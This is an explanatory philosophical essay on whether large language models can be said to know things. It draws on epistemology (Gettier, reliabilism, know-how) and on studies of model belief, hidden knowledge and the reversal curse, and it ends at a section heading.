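# Whether language models can be said to know things

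## What "know" covers, and how a language model is made

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in small pieces, calculating each piece from the text that came before it. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People who use them casually say that the model knows French, or knows the boiling point of ethanol, or doesn't know what day it is. Whether sentences like these are literally true is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. The question is hard partly because "know" has several uses even when applied to people.

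A nurse who knows how to place a drip, the thin tube that carries fluid into a vein, can tell a student which veins to try first and what swelling around the needle means. She can also do it herself, including a slight change of angle that she would struggle to describe. She is in the room, with the arm in front of her. She learned on a rubber arm and then on patients, and she remembers some of her early failures. If she gets it wrong, the patient suffers and she has to answer for it.

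That makes five parts, and each has a philosophical tradition behind it:

- **Information** is a true content that someone holds in a form she can draw on. Fred Dretske built an account of knowledge around it.
- **Skill** is a reliable ability to do something, whether or not its owner can explain it. Gilbert Ryle made it a topic of its own in 1949.
- **Presence** is contact with the thing known, by perceiving it, experiencing it or being there. Empiricists have long treated it as the place where knowledge starts.
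- **History** is how a state came about, together with any memory of its coming about. Alvin Goldman's causal theory of 1967 made the first of these a condition of knowledge.
- **Stakes** are what depends on being right, for the knower or for those who rely on her. Jason Stanley, John Hawthorne, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath have argued that the cost of error bears on whether someone knows at all.

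The list is only a way to organize the discussion, not a standard definition of knowledge. It partly resembles the account in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, where Piccinini and Hetherington argue that knowing a fact consists of having and exercising several abilities: representing the fact, grounding the representation in the fact, using it to guide action when needed, and storing traces of it. Their account covers information, skill, and some of history and presence, but not stakes. They limit their argument to the basic empirical knowledge that most animals have.

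### Facts, skills and acquaintance

Philosophers usually separate three kinds of knowing. Hannon's *Knowledge, Concept of* gives an example of each: knowing that dogs are mammals (knowledge-that), knowing how to ride a bicycle (know-how) and knowing one's wife (acquaintance). Acquaintance is direct awareness of a thing, as opposed to knowing truths about it. A biographer may know more facts about a woman than her husband does without ever having met her.

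Philosophers dispute how the three relate, especially when it comes to skills. Intellectualists hold that know-how is knowledge of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates an obvious objection with a learner at a swimming pool. An instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully says that the learner could swim that way too. The learner now knows a true answer to the question "How could I swim?" but still doesn't know how to swim. Intellectualists reply that the learner knows the right fact but doesn't grasp it under the "practical mode of presentation" that know-how requires. Critics find that phrase obscure, and some suspect that it reintroduces know-how under another name. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparing it with a computer program, which breaks a task down into steps that the machine can already carry out.

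Other languages mark the distinctions with separate verbs, but they don't all divide them the same way. French uses *savoir* for facts and *connaître* for people and places. It also uses *savoir* for skills, as in *Marie sait nager*, literally "Marie knows to swim". German uses *wissen* for facts and *kennen* for acquaintance, but a third verb, *können*, for skills such as swimming. The blog post *Knowing How, Savoir Faire, and Wissen Wie* points out that *können* otherwise comes close to English "can".

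In Russian, a speaker can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano (*znaet kak*) but doesn't know how to play it (*ne umeyet*). This doesn't have to mean that there are two different states of knowing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the first half may mean that John knows how one plays the piano, and the second that he can't play it himself. Vocabulary is decent evidence that people find these things worth telling apart, but poor evidence of how many kinds of knowledge there are, since counting by French words would give a different number than counting by German ones.

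### What turns a true belief into knowledge

Most theories of knowledge are about knowledge of facts, and most of the discussion starts from the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. On this analysis, someone knows a proposition P exactly when P is true, she believes P, and she is justified in believing P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the conditions with simple cases. Nobody can know that eighty-four is a prime number, because it isn't one. A man who feels certain, for no reason, that a coin will land tails doesn't know that it will, even if it does, because the justification condition excludes lucky guesses. Being justified doesn't require having given an argument. Most people know that five plus five is ten but wouldn't know how to defend it. Whether language models have beliefs is a separate dispute.

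According to the usual story, this was the standard view from Plato to the middle of the twentieth century. Timothy Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, calls that story a legend and says Plato considered the analysis but did not endorse it. Nobody disputes that Edmund Gettier damaged the analysis in a short paper of 1963. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that his friend Jones owns a Ford. Smith picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. He has no idea where Brown is, but the inference is good, since the first half alone would make the whole sentence true. In fact, Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet almost every epistemologist agrees that he doesn't know it.

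Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that most attempts to repair the definition by adding a fourth condition must fail. She gave a recipe for constructing counterexamples, which an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out. The recipe starts with a justified belief that meets the new condition but happens to be false, then changes the story so that luck makes the belief true. It works against any added condition that doesn't itself guarantee truth.

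Reliabilists drop the justification requirement and count a true belief as knowledge when it comes from a process that usually yields truths. Dretske liked this because he wanted to say that frogs, rats and his dog can know things without crediting them with sophisticated reasoning. But it doesn't escape Gettier's problem. In one example, Henry is driving through a county full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the one real barn. His eyesight is reliable and his belief that he sees a barn is true, but he seems to be right by luck. Some philosophers therefore require safety, meaning that the belief is true in all nearby possible situations in which the person holds it. Henry's belief looks unsafe, since he could easily have looked at a fake. It remains vague how similar a situation must be to count as "nearby".

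Reliabilism appeals to anyone who wants to say that a language model knows things, because researchers can measure how often its answers are right. But it is hard to say which process they are measuring. The same model might be right about nearly every European capital and wrong about half the obscure journal articles it cites. Its reliability is middling if the process is "answering questions" but excellent if the process is "answering questions about European capitals". Epistemologists call this the generality problem. It arises for people too, but there is at least some agreement about where one human faculty, such as eyesight, ends and another begins.

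Reliabilism is part of a wider dispute over whether a knower must be able to see what supports her belief. Internalists say that what justifies a belief must lie within the believer, and a common version adds that she must be able to find it by introspection. Externalists deny this and hold that a person who forms a belief by a reliable process may be justified even if she has no idea that the process is reliable. In a 1966 example from Colin Radford, who used it to argue against the belief condition, Albert thinks he is guessing on a history quiz, yet he correctly gives 1603 as the year of Queen Elizabeth's death and gets most of the other answers right. He evidently learned these things once and never forgot them. An externalist can easily credit Albert with knowledge, but an internalist will hesitate, because Albert can find nothing in his own mind to show that 1603 is better than a guess.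 The dispute has practical consequences for language models, since it is fairly easy to score a model's answers but harder to find out what access the model has to its grounds for them.

"Know" may also have a weaker sense, in which true belief is enough. Hawthorne points out that if someone asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the natural answer is the number who say "Vienna", whatever their reasons. If this is a real sense of the word, a model with true beliefs has knowledge, and the only open question is whether models have such beliefs. But most of the philosophers who accept the weak sense think there is also a stronger one, and that theories of knowledge are about the stronger one.

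### Four readings of the bundle

No analysis of knowledge is generally accepted, so there is no agreed checklist for judging whether a language model knows something. We can still ask how the nurse's five parts are related, and the answer determines what it means if one is missing.

On the *all-parts reading*, someone must have all five parts to know something. Justified true belief works the same way, since each of its conditions is necessary and together they are supposed to be sufficient. Taken literally, the five parts are too strict a test even for people. Many people who know that Paris is in France have never been there, can't remember learning it and stand to lose nothing by being wrong. A defender would have to loosen the parts. History might require only that the belief was formed in the right way, even if the person can't remember forming it, and presence might be second-hand,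 through other people who were there.

On the *enough-parts reading*, someone who has most of the five parts knows, and no single part is required. Many people think of games in the same way. Chess, football and patience have no single feature that makes them all games, but each has enough of the typical ones. The Paris example poses no problem for this reading. But the reading has no rule for how many parts are enough, or whether some count for more than others, so a person can set the threshold wherever it gives the verdict she started with.

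On the *one-state reading*, the parts are signs of a single state, just as fever, a cough and a shadow on an X-ray are signs of pneumonia. A patient can have pneumonia without the cough. Williamson holds that knowing is a mental state in its own right and can't be understood as belief plus some prior factors. He has no list of five parts, but his view allows several of them to be evidence of the state rather than ingredients of it. Hannon mentions a related possibility, that knowledge is a natural kind like gold or water, which science would have to investigate. If either view is right, a missing part removes one piece of evidence for the state, and we have to look for other evidence. But people learned to read these signs in other people, so signs that are reliable in humans may be much less reliable, or useless, in machines.

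On the *many-kinds reading*, the English word "know" covers several different things, so a missing part rules out one kind of knowing but may leave the others intact. The German verbs support this reading. Colin McGinn opposed it in 1984 by requiring any account of knowledge to show what unites knowing how, knowing who and knowing that. Hannon replies that other languages do not always use one word for these, so there may be no unity to find, though he admits that one might still wonder why English does. The reading risks making every case easy, because whenever a supposed knower fails a test, one can say that the test was for another kind of knowledge. To have any force, it needs independent grounds for separating the kinds, such as people who have one without the other.

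Suppose the nurse develops a tremor and moves to teaching on the same ward. She can no longer place a drip, but she still has the information, the contact with patients, the memories and the responsibility. On the all-parts reading, she no longer knows how to place one. On the enough-parts reading, she probably still does. On the one-state reading, the tremor has removed the most visible sign of her knowledge but doesn't show whether she still has it, and a colleague might detect it in the way she corrects a student's grip. On the many-kinds reading, she has lost a practical kind of knowing and kept a factual one. More detail about her hands would not help us decide which reading is right.

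### How a model comes to have answers

A language model begins as a very large collection of numbers, its weights, which start out at random. Engineers collect an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The training program feeds the model a stretch of this text. For each position the model calculates a probability for every token that might come next, and the program compares the result with the token that really does come next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the real token:

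error = −ln p

If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.20 after "is", the error is about 1.61. At a probability of 0.25 it would be about 1.39, and at 1 it would be zero. (These probabilities are made up for illustration.) The program works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, shifts all the weights very slightly in those directions, and moves on to more text. For a large model, it does this over trillions of tokens.

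Training on an encyclopedia article about France makes many tiny changes to weights that millions of other documents also change. The finished model has no separate record of the article that it could open and consult. Passages that appear very often in the training text are a partial exception, because a model can sometimes reproduce them word for word, but it still generates them token by token. Training also doesn't mark anything as true. Developers choose and filter the text beforehand, but a line from a novel and a line from a physics textbook then enter the calculation of error in the same way. The model gets facts right to the extent that getting them right helps it predict what people write.

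At this stage the model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as if completing an exam paper. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations in which an assistant replies helpfully. They also have it write many replies, score them, and adjust the weights so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The scores may come from human raters or other models, and in mathematics and programming a program can often check the answer directly. This further training changes the same weights that hold whatever the model learned earlier, so it affects which information the model gives and how confidently, as well as its tone.

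In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed while the contents of the context window change. The context window is the text the model can take into account while it produces an answer, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any document the user has pasted in. When the model uses a search tool, it writes a query, and other software runs the search and inserts the results into the context window. Software can also save text from one conversation as notes and insert it into a later one. A fact in a model's answer may therefore have come from training that ended months ago or from a web page that entered the context window a second earlier, and the wording of the answer often doesn't show which.

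### What the knower would be

So when someone asks whether "the model" knows something, there are at least three things she might mean.

She might mean the weights, which store the model's lasting information and are the same in every conversation with a given version. But a file of weights cannot answer questions until a computer runs it, and it is hard to see why a stored file would know things any more than a printed encyclopedia does.

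She might mean the assistant, the character that further training shapes and that says "I" in a conversation. Most users have this in mind. It answers, gives reasons and admits to doubts, so it at least behaves like something that knows. Its boundaries are odd, though, because it takes part in a huge number of conversations at once, and a fact a user types into one is absent from the rest.

Or she might mean the whole system, which includes the model, its context window, search tools and saved notes, and the software that connects them. If someone asks for tomorrow's first train to Leeds a week after the timetable changed, the weights can't contain the answer, but a system with a search tool can find it. Similarly, a nurse who doesn't know a dose but knows which page of the ward handbook gives it will know the dose a minute later. People's intuitions differ on whether she and the handbook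 together knew it all along.

Philosophers have a similar dispute about brains. Some think it is a fallacy to say that a brain knows something, since knowing belongs to the whole person. Piccinini and Hetherington disagree, siding with Jerry Fodor's view that we can attribute knowledge to the workings of a person's parts, and ought to explain it by them. Someone who agrees with them about brains has a reason to take a language model's weights seriously as a candidate for what knows. The comparison is limited because everyone agrees on what the whole is for a person, while this is disputed for a language model. A sentence such as "the model doesn't know today's date" can be true of the weights, which stopped changing when training ended, but false of an assistant whose instructions include the date.

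## Whether a model that calls platypuses mammals holds the information

Of the nurse's five parts, information is the one a language model seems most obviously to have, since it answers a great many factual questions correctly. But a single right answer is weak evidence, because the same model may give other answers that conflict with it. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, worked through a small example with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with about eight billion weights and some further training as an assistant.

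Researchers asked a model several questions separately and had it pick the most probable token at every step, so chance played no part in the answers. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur and that they lay eggs, but it answered no when asked "Do mammals lay eggs?" At face value, these answers can't all be true. Does the model still know that platypuses are mammals?

### Five definitions and their verdicts

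Fierro and colleagues took five accounts of knowledge from philosophy and rewrote each as a condition on a model. They start from belief. A model M believes a proposition p, on their definition, when it gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives. They add the comparison because most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. Then they define a stricter state, belief⁺. M believes⁺ p if and only if

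1. M believes p;
2. M believes every q that follows from p;
3. M believes no q that implies that p is false.

On the first definition, M knows p if and only if p is true and M believes⁺ p. The idea comes from Crispin Sartwell, who argued in 1992 that knowledge is merely true belief, but also that nobody can hold a belief without holding related ones. Llama-3 meets condition 1, and its answer about fur is some evidence that it meets condition 2. It fails condition 3 because its two answers about eggs combine into "platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not", which implies that platypuses aren't mammals. On this definition, then, Llama-3 doesn't know that platypuses are mammals.

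Adding justification to the definition reverses the verdict, because the notion of belief becomes less strict. A model M knows a proposition p if and only if p is true, M believes p in the ordinary sense, and M (or its inference to p) is "partially interpretable". In practice, partial interpretability means that M can give a sound rationale or that a researcher can trace the answer to training text that states p. When asked for a step-by-step explanation, Llama-3 listed warm blood, milk and fur as features that platypuses share with other mammals, and eggs, the bill and the venomous spur as peculiarities. It then classed platypuses as monotremes, the mammals that lay eggs. Fierro and colleagues judged the steps correct and concluded that the model knows platypuses are mammals.

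That reading was generous, because the model wrote in its explanation that a platypus's fur is "not very visible", when dense fur covers most of the animal. In its separate answer about fur, the model also wrote that platypuses have fur but no hair, although fur is hair. The inference survives both mistakes, because the fact that platypuses produce milk is enough to support it. But someone still has to decide how many mistakes a justification can contain, because the definition doesn't specify a limit.

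The third definition, which follows Linda Zagzebski, makes knowledge depend on intellectual virtue. M knows p if and only if p is true, M believes p, and only truthfulness motivates M's belief. To test this, a researcher would have to trace the model's answer to training text that states p, and then show that the model can tell that text from unreliable text. Fierro and colleagues did not attempt this for Llama-3, so they give no verdict under this definition.

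The fourth treats knowledge as belief that leads to correct predictions, an idea they draw from J. L. Austin. M knows p if and only if M probably has the first kind of knowledge of p, and probably has it of each relevant q that one would believe if one believed p. They conclude that Llama-3 passes, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true most of the time. This is odd, since they had just found with their own test that the model lacks the first kind of knowledge of p. An appendix has a looser version, on which M must believe p and believe its consequences with a probability above some threshold, such as 0.95. Llama-3 might well pass that, but one question about fur is not enough to estimate the probability.

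On the last definition, a model knows a proposition if and only if the proposition is in the model's "knowledge bank". If the bank is whatever the model outputs, Llama-3 knows that platypuses are mammals, but it also knows every falsehood it has produced. If the bank is a separate component inside the model, we can't yet tell whether Llama-3 knows that platypuses are mammals, because Fierro and colleagues were not aware of anyone who had found such a component. They advise against using this definition.

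### Whether the answers contradict each other

The negative verdict depends on reading "mammals do not lay eggs" as "no mammal lays eggs". People seldom use such sentences that way. "Dogs have four legs" is true although some dogs have three. Linguists call such sentences generics, and they can be true despite many exceptions. Only five of the more than six thousand living mammal species lay eggs. A biology teacher could tell a class that mammals don't lay eggs, then describe the platypus as a mammal that does, without contradicting herself.

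The model's other answers leave unclear whether it treats live birth as a requirement for being a mammal. Asked what a mammal is, it listed live birth among the key characteristics and contrasted it with egg-laying in birds and reptiles, which sounds like a strict rule. But in the step-by-step explanation, it wrote that platypuses lay eggs instead of bearing live young "like most other mammals", which allows exceptions. The published answer to "Do mammals lay eggs?" breaks off after two short phrases, so the omitted part may have mentioned monotremes. A better question would have been "Do any mammals lay eggs?" Answering no would contradict the model's other answers, while answering yes would remove the contradiction, which is the only ground for denying that the model knows.

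Condition 3 would be too strict even if the contradiction were real. The test combines two separate answers into one belief. If that is allowed, three answers can be combined too, and "platypuses are mammals, platypuses lay eggs, and no mammal lays eggs" is a contradiction. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every proposition, including that Paris is not in France. A single inconsistency would therefore make the model fail condition 3 for everything, leaving it with no knowledge at all. The same goes for any person whose beliefs can't all be true, which is probably everyone. Some logics, including relevance logic, don't allow a contradiction to imply everything. Fierro and colleagues mention relevance logic, but only in connection with predictive knowledge.

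I don't think we can learn much about current systems from this example, either way. Llama-3-8B was small even in 2024, and a 2026 assistant would very probably mention monotremes without prompting. The general problem remains for larger models, because a test of condition 2 can only sample a proposition's consequences.

Fierro and colleagues also attribute two of the definitions to philosophers who don't fit them well. One is Robert Nozick, whom they credit with justified true belief, though he is known for a different account, on which knowledge tracks the truth. He required that the person believe p, that she would not believe it if it were false, and that she would still believe it if things were slightly different but p were still true. Llama-3 does fairly well on the second requirement, because if platypuses were not mammals, zoologists would presumably have written something else and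 the training text would have been different. The third is less certain, because the smallest change in circumstances for a model is a change of wording, and models sometimes fail when the wording changes. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but gives Hamburg for a longer phrase with the same meaning.

They associate the knowledge bank with Timothy Williamson, whose view they describe as relativist, and they leave truth out of its condition for knowledge. Williamson does treat knowledge as basic, but he is not a relativist about it, and he holds that nobody can know a falsehood. The knowledge bank is therefore a poor test of whether his approach suits language models.

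### What specialists and other people say

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people. About half called themselves philosophers and 36% computer scientists. Respondents read an invented story in which forensic and DNA evidence establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. They then rated statements that expressed the five definitions, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, ratings of 1 or 2 count as disagreement and ratings of 4 or 5 as agreement.

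| Definition | Verdict on Llama-3 | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | Does not know | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | Knows | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Virtue | None | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct prediction | Knows | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |
| Knowledge bank | None | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |

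Among the philosophers, 54% said that language models don't know things now and 11% said that they do. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. Both groups were more open to the idea that models could know things in theory, with 24% of philosophers saying yes and 33% no, and 55% of computer scientists saying yes and 21% no. Few respondents thought that only humans can know things (22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists).

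The groups were small, about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists judging by the percentages, so the 11% is about six people. The respondents were volunteers recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts, and they were judging the models of 2024. The survey also left out the requirement that a knower believe whatever follows from what she knows, so the first definition, as respondents rated it, was weaker than the test that Llama-3 failed.

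Fierro and colleagues suggest that the two professions disagree about models because they favour different definitions. I doubt this explains the philosophers' answers. Nearly half of them accepted justified true belief, a definition Llama-3 meets, but only about one in nine said models know anything. The doubters may think that a model's rationale doesn't count as justification, or that models have no beliefs at all. The survey didn't ask about belief.

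In everyday speech, people say that ChatGPT knows things as readily as they say it of a colleague. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that this need not mean much, since people also say that a phone thinks it is in the car park or that a watch doesn't realize the clocks have changed. He considers such talk harmless because nobody takes it seriously enough to ask the watch to get it right next time. But people do correct ChatGPT and expect a better answer, so by this measure they take talk of its knowledge much more seriously. Shanahan grants that the matter is less clear with language models.

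In *Going Whole Hog*, a defence of the view that language models have minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that saying a model knows something is neither loose talk nor pretence. Part of their case concerns when speakers take back what they said. Someone who says at two minutes to three that it's three o'clock will usually retreat if a listener insists on precision. If "ChatGPT knows the capital of Mongolia" were loose in the same way, speakers should retreat from that too. Perhaps they don't, but I can easily imagine many users saying under pressure that it doesn't *really* know. A survey of ordinary speakers would be better evidence than philosophers' sense of what people would say.

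### Whether models have beliefs

Four of the five definitions require belief, and Fierro and colleagues stipulate that high confidence counts as belief. Shanahan would object to this. He separates the bare model, which predicts sequences of tokens, from the system around it. A developer who gives the bare model "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next in human writing, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer. "The Shire" is an equally good answer for a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. One sentence is about a real event and the other about a novel, but the model operates the same way on both. Shanahan calls it a category mistake to confuse knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing where Burundi is. Otherwise, someone who knows that "little" follows "Twinkle,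 twinkle" would know that twinkle twinkle little, which is not something that can be known.

The nursery rhyme shows that predicting a word is different from knowing a fact, but it doesn't rule out a system that does both. Cappelen and Dever call the inference from "it predicts words" to "it only predicts words" the "just an X" fallacy, and compare it to concluding that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he is one. But Shanahan also argues that, although training may produce unexpected mechanisms inside a model, none of them can be sensitive to truth, because the bare model can't check its words against anything outside text. He accepts that the model stores knowledge as an encyclopedia does, without believing its entries.

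He is less strict about whole systems. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether a chatbot has beliefs, though he says the simple question-answering systems of 2022 do not. In his view, a believer must be able to revise its beliefs in light of evidence from the world. He admits that talk of belief would be more compelling for a system that regularly consulted a site such as Wikipedia and corrected its own weights to match. Many of today's assistants can search the web, run programs and correct themselves when the result is wrong, though most do not alter their own weights. They come closer to meeting his condition than the systems he was describing. He would still urge caution, because talk of belief developed among creatures who share a world and an evolutionary history, and an assistant does not share these in the same way.

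Cappelen and Dever answer the point about revision with an example. A user tells ChatGPT that a bag holds 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that he has drawn a marble at random. ChatGPT puts its confidence that the marble is red at 99.9%. The user adds that the marble is small, and ChatGPT correctly lowers its confidence to 0%. But this revision happens in the context window and is lost when the conversation ends, and all the evidence came from the user's description. Whether that is evidence "from the world" in Shanahan's sense depends on whether hearing about a thing is a way of being in contact with it, as Cappelen and Dever think it is.

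In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. A belief's standard of correctness is truth, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false. Not all representations have this standard. Someone who falsely imagines that he is head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake, though he would have if he believed it. In the first stage of training, a model is trained only to predict text. Suppose it does this using an internal picture of the world, and that a simpler but false picture would predict the text better. The false picture would then be doing what it is supposed to do. So the model's picture isn't a set of beliefs, even if it happens to be true.

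When human raters reward truthful replies during further training, being true becomes part of the function of the model's states. Connecting the model to a camera might do the same, as might training it on text that developers chose because it was true. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models with only the first stage of training generally lack beliefs, while fine-tuned ones may well have them. They acknowledge a difficulty, since raters reward what they believe to be true and are sometimes wrong.

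On their account, it isn't enough for training text to be true by accident. Suppose two developers train on the same text, one because it was true and the other because it was cheap, and end up with identical weights. The first model may then have beliefs while the second doesn't, although no question would reveal a difference between them. Some philosophers accept this sort of result for hearts and kidneys, whose functions depend on how they evolved, but I find it hard to accept for belief.

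The account does help with the platypus, because Hofweber and colleagues distinguish the irrational, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, from the arational, such as a toaster. If Llama-3 had gone through only the first stage of training, contradictory answers would not be a failing, because the text it learned from constantly contradicts itself. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct has had further training, and if that training rewarded truthfulness, the norm of consistency applies to it and a real contradiction about eggs would make it irrational. Only something with beliefs can be irrational in this sense, so the contradiction would be a fault in the model's beliefs rather than a reason to deny that it has any.

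They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. Give it the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways it might assent, such as "yes" and "indeed". Call the total as(p), and let ds(p) be the total for all the ways it might dissent. The model's credence in p, meaning the strength of its belief, is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

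Suppose a model gives assent a probability of 0.80, dissent 0.05, and evasive or irrelevant replies 0.15. Its credence is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05), or about 0.94. Dividing by the sum of assent and dissent keeps evasive replies from making the belief look weaker than it is. A researcher could settle the question about eggs the same way, by measuring the model's credence in "no mammal lays eggs" directly. The method works only for beliefs that show up in answers, and Hofweber and colleagues say it would fail for a model that can lie.

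### From answering to knowing

Cappelen and Dever start with the fact that people ask ChatGPT questions and it answers them, rather than with belief. If something keeps giving correct answers to different questions about a subject, they infer that it knows a good deal about that subject, and therefore that it has beliefs about it. They treat the answers as evidence of knowledge, without claiming that knowledge consists in answering. Teachers reason the same way when they set exams, and if correct answers weren't evidence of knowledge, it would be hard to find out what anybody knows. Cappelen and Dever also warn against treating mistakes as proof that a mind is absent, since children say many wrong and inconsistent things and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. They therefore wouldn't see a contradiction about platypuses as strong evidence that a model lacks beliefs.

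Hofweber and colleagues consider a similar argument from knowledge to belief and find it too simple. A person can learn about the world from a dictionary, or learn which animals live nearby from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Cappelen and Dever could reply that snow doesn't answer questions. That is fair, but the reply depends entirely on the claim that the model does answer them, and Shanahan would say that it only continues a text in which an answer is likely to come next. Exams also work partly because teachers know how students arrive at their answers. A teacher learns little from an exam if the class has already seen the paper, and a language model may have seen many exam papers in training.

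Someone might accept that models have true beliefs but deny that those beliefs are justified. Cappelen and Dever reply first that models can give reasons. ChatGPT, for example, can explain at some length why it holds that the Velvet Underground influenced punk. For a bare fact, such as that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, they suggest that a model's disposition to continue a text in a certain way may be evidence for the model, just as a sentence striking English speakers as wrong is evidence for them that it is ungrammatical. Long exposure to the language trained that reaction, and speakers usually can't state the rule behind it.

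The comparison depends on reliability. A speaker's sense of grammar is good evidence because it is nearly always right about her own language. A model's disposition to continue a text is less reliable, as the earlier contrast between capitals and obscure articles suggests. If it is evidence at all, it is good evidence on some subjects and bad on others, and the model would need some way to distinguish the two. Cappelen and Dever leave open whether the differences between the two kinds of training matter.

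*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested how fifteen models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3, handle the words "know" and "believe", using 13,000 questions. One kind had the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", to which the answer is always yes. The models averaged 92.1% accuracy when p was true but only 54.4% when it was false. When a user wrote that he believed cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis and asked whether he believed it, GPT-4o replied that this couldn't be determined. The models did better on other people's false beliefs, at 80.7%. Suzgun and colleagues found the same weakness with a speaker's own false beliefs in a larger 2025 version that included newer models.

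They take this as a sign that models have a poor grasp of the difference between belief and fact, which seems right. But the mistake also bears on the dispute over truth. A system with no sensitivity to truth would have no reason to do worse when p is false, because the prompt contains the correct answer either way. These models seem to have responded to whether p is true when the question was about the speaker. That fits Hofweber and colleagues' suggestion that further training can make truth a target for a model's states, although a habit of repeating what most texts assert would produce the same pattern.

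### Answers that a model holds but does not give

All these tests judge a model by what it outputs. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues asked whether models hold more facts than they express. To avoid relying on a single reply, they defined knowledge of a question by ranking. They paired each of many correct answers with each of many incorrect ones, and scored the model by the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranked higher. The ranking can come from the probabilities the model gives to the answers, which are visible from outside, or from a small classifier that reads the model's internal states while it processes each answer. If the classifier's ranking gives a higher score, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

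The study found hidden knowledge consistently, though the amount differed between models. In the most extreme case, the internal score was perfect, yet the model was very unlikely to produce the right answer even once in many attempts. Having a model answer many times and picking the best answer can improve results, but that can't work if the right answer never comes up.

Most of us would say that a woman who can't recall an actor's name, but rejects four wrong ones and recognizes the fifth, knew it all along. The model's case is similar, except that a classifier built by researchers, rather than the model itself, does the recognizing. The classifier learned from examples which internal states go with correct answers. A critic could say that these states are like the tracks in the snow, informative to someone who can read them but of no use to the snow. I think this is right for a model that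 never gives the answer and never acts on it. Information, in the sense of the nurse's first part, has to be in a form that its owner can draw on, and such a model isn't drawing on it. In ordinary cases, where the right answer comes up sometimes, the model has the information but uses it badly.

The finding also counts against Shanahan's claim that the mechanisms inside a bare model can't be sensitive to whether its words are true. If a classifier can separate right answers from wrong ones by reading the model's internal states, those states contain information that correlates with truth on the test questions. That information may only reflect what reliable texts tend to agree on, but people learn much of what they know about Mongolia or the Moon in the same way.

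### Facts that work in one direction

A model may also recall a fact when asked in one direction but not in the other. Lukas Berglund and colleagues described this limit in 2023 and named it the reversal curse. They trained models on invented statements of the form "A is B", for example that a fictional person composed a fictional piece of music. The models could then name the piece when given the person, but when given the piece and asked for the composer, they did no better than chance. The researchers found the same pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

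The models had no difficulty with the logic, since a model can usually reverse "A is B" when that sentence is in its context window. The limit affects what training has stored in the weights. Training adjusts a model to predict later words from earlier ones, so a text in which Cruise's name always comes before his mother's trains it in only one direction.

People also find some things easier to recall in one direction, such as the alphabet. But someone who has just learned who composed a piece, and who remembers it, can name the composer when she hears the title. If she couldn't, we would suspect that she had memorized a sentence without understanding it. On the strict definition by Fierro and colleagues, a model with this limit fails condition 2, since "Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" implies "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Cruise" and the model doesn't believe the second. That verdict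 seems more reasonable here than it did for the platypus, because the two sentences state the same fact and the implication is therefore harder to overlook than a remote consequence would be.

I still wouldn't say that the model lacks the information, because it answers one of the two questions reliably and not by chance. It has the information in a form that lets it answer some questions but not others. This limit can be harder to see in newer assistants. One with a search tool can look up Pfeiffer's name. One that writes out its reasoning first can list actors of about the right age, recall each one's mother, and stop when a name matches. Both methods can work even if the weights store the fact in only one direction, so a correct answer doesn't show that they store it in both. To find out, a researcher would have to switch off the search tool, require an immediate answer, and use a less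 famous family, since the Cruise example has appeared in so many articles that newer models have probably been trained on it in both directions.

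## Facts about a garden the model has never visited

If you ask a chatbot where the Koraku-en garden is, it will correctly answer Okayama, a city in western Japan. L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, discusses this example in a January 2026 article in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. The model has the information, but it lacks presence, another of the nurse's five parts. It has never been to the garden. Developers now train some models on photographs as well as text, but the fact about Okayama could have come entirely from text. Plato described two people who, like the model, are right about something they haven't seen, and he denied that either of them knows it.

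### The road to Larissa and the jury

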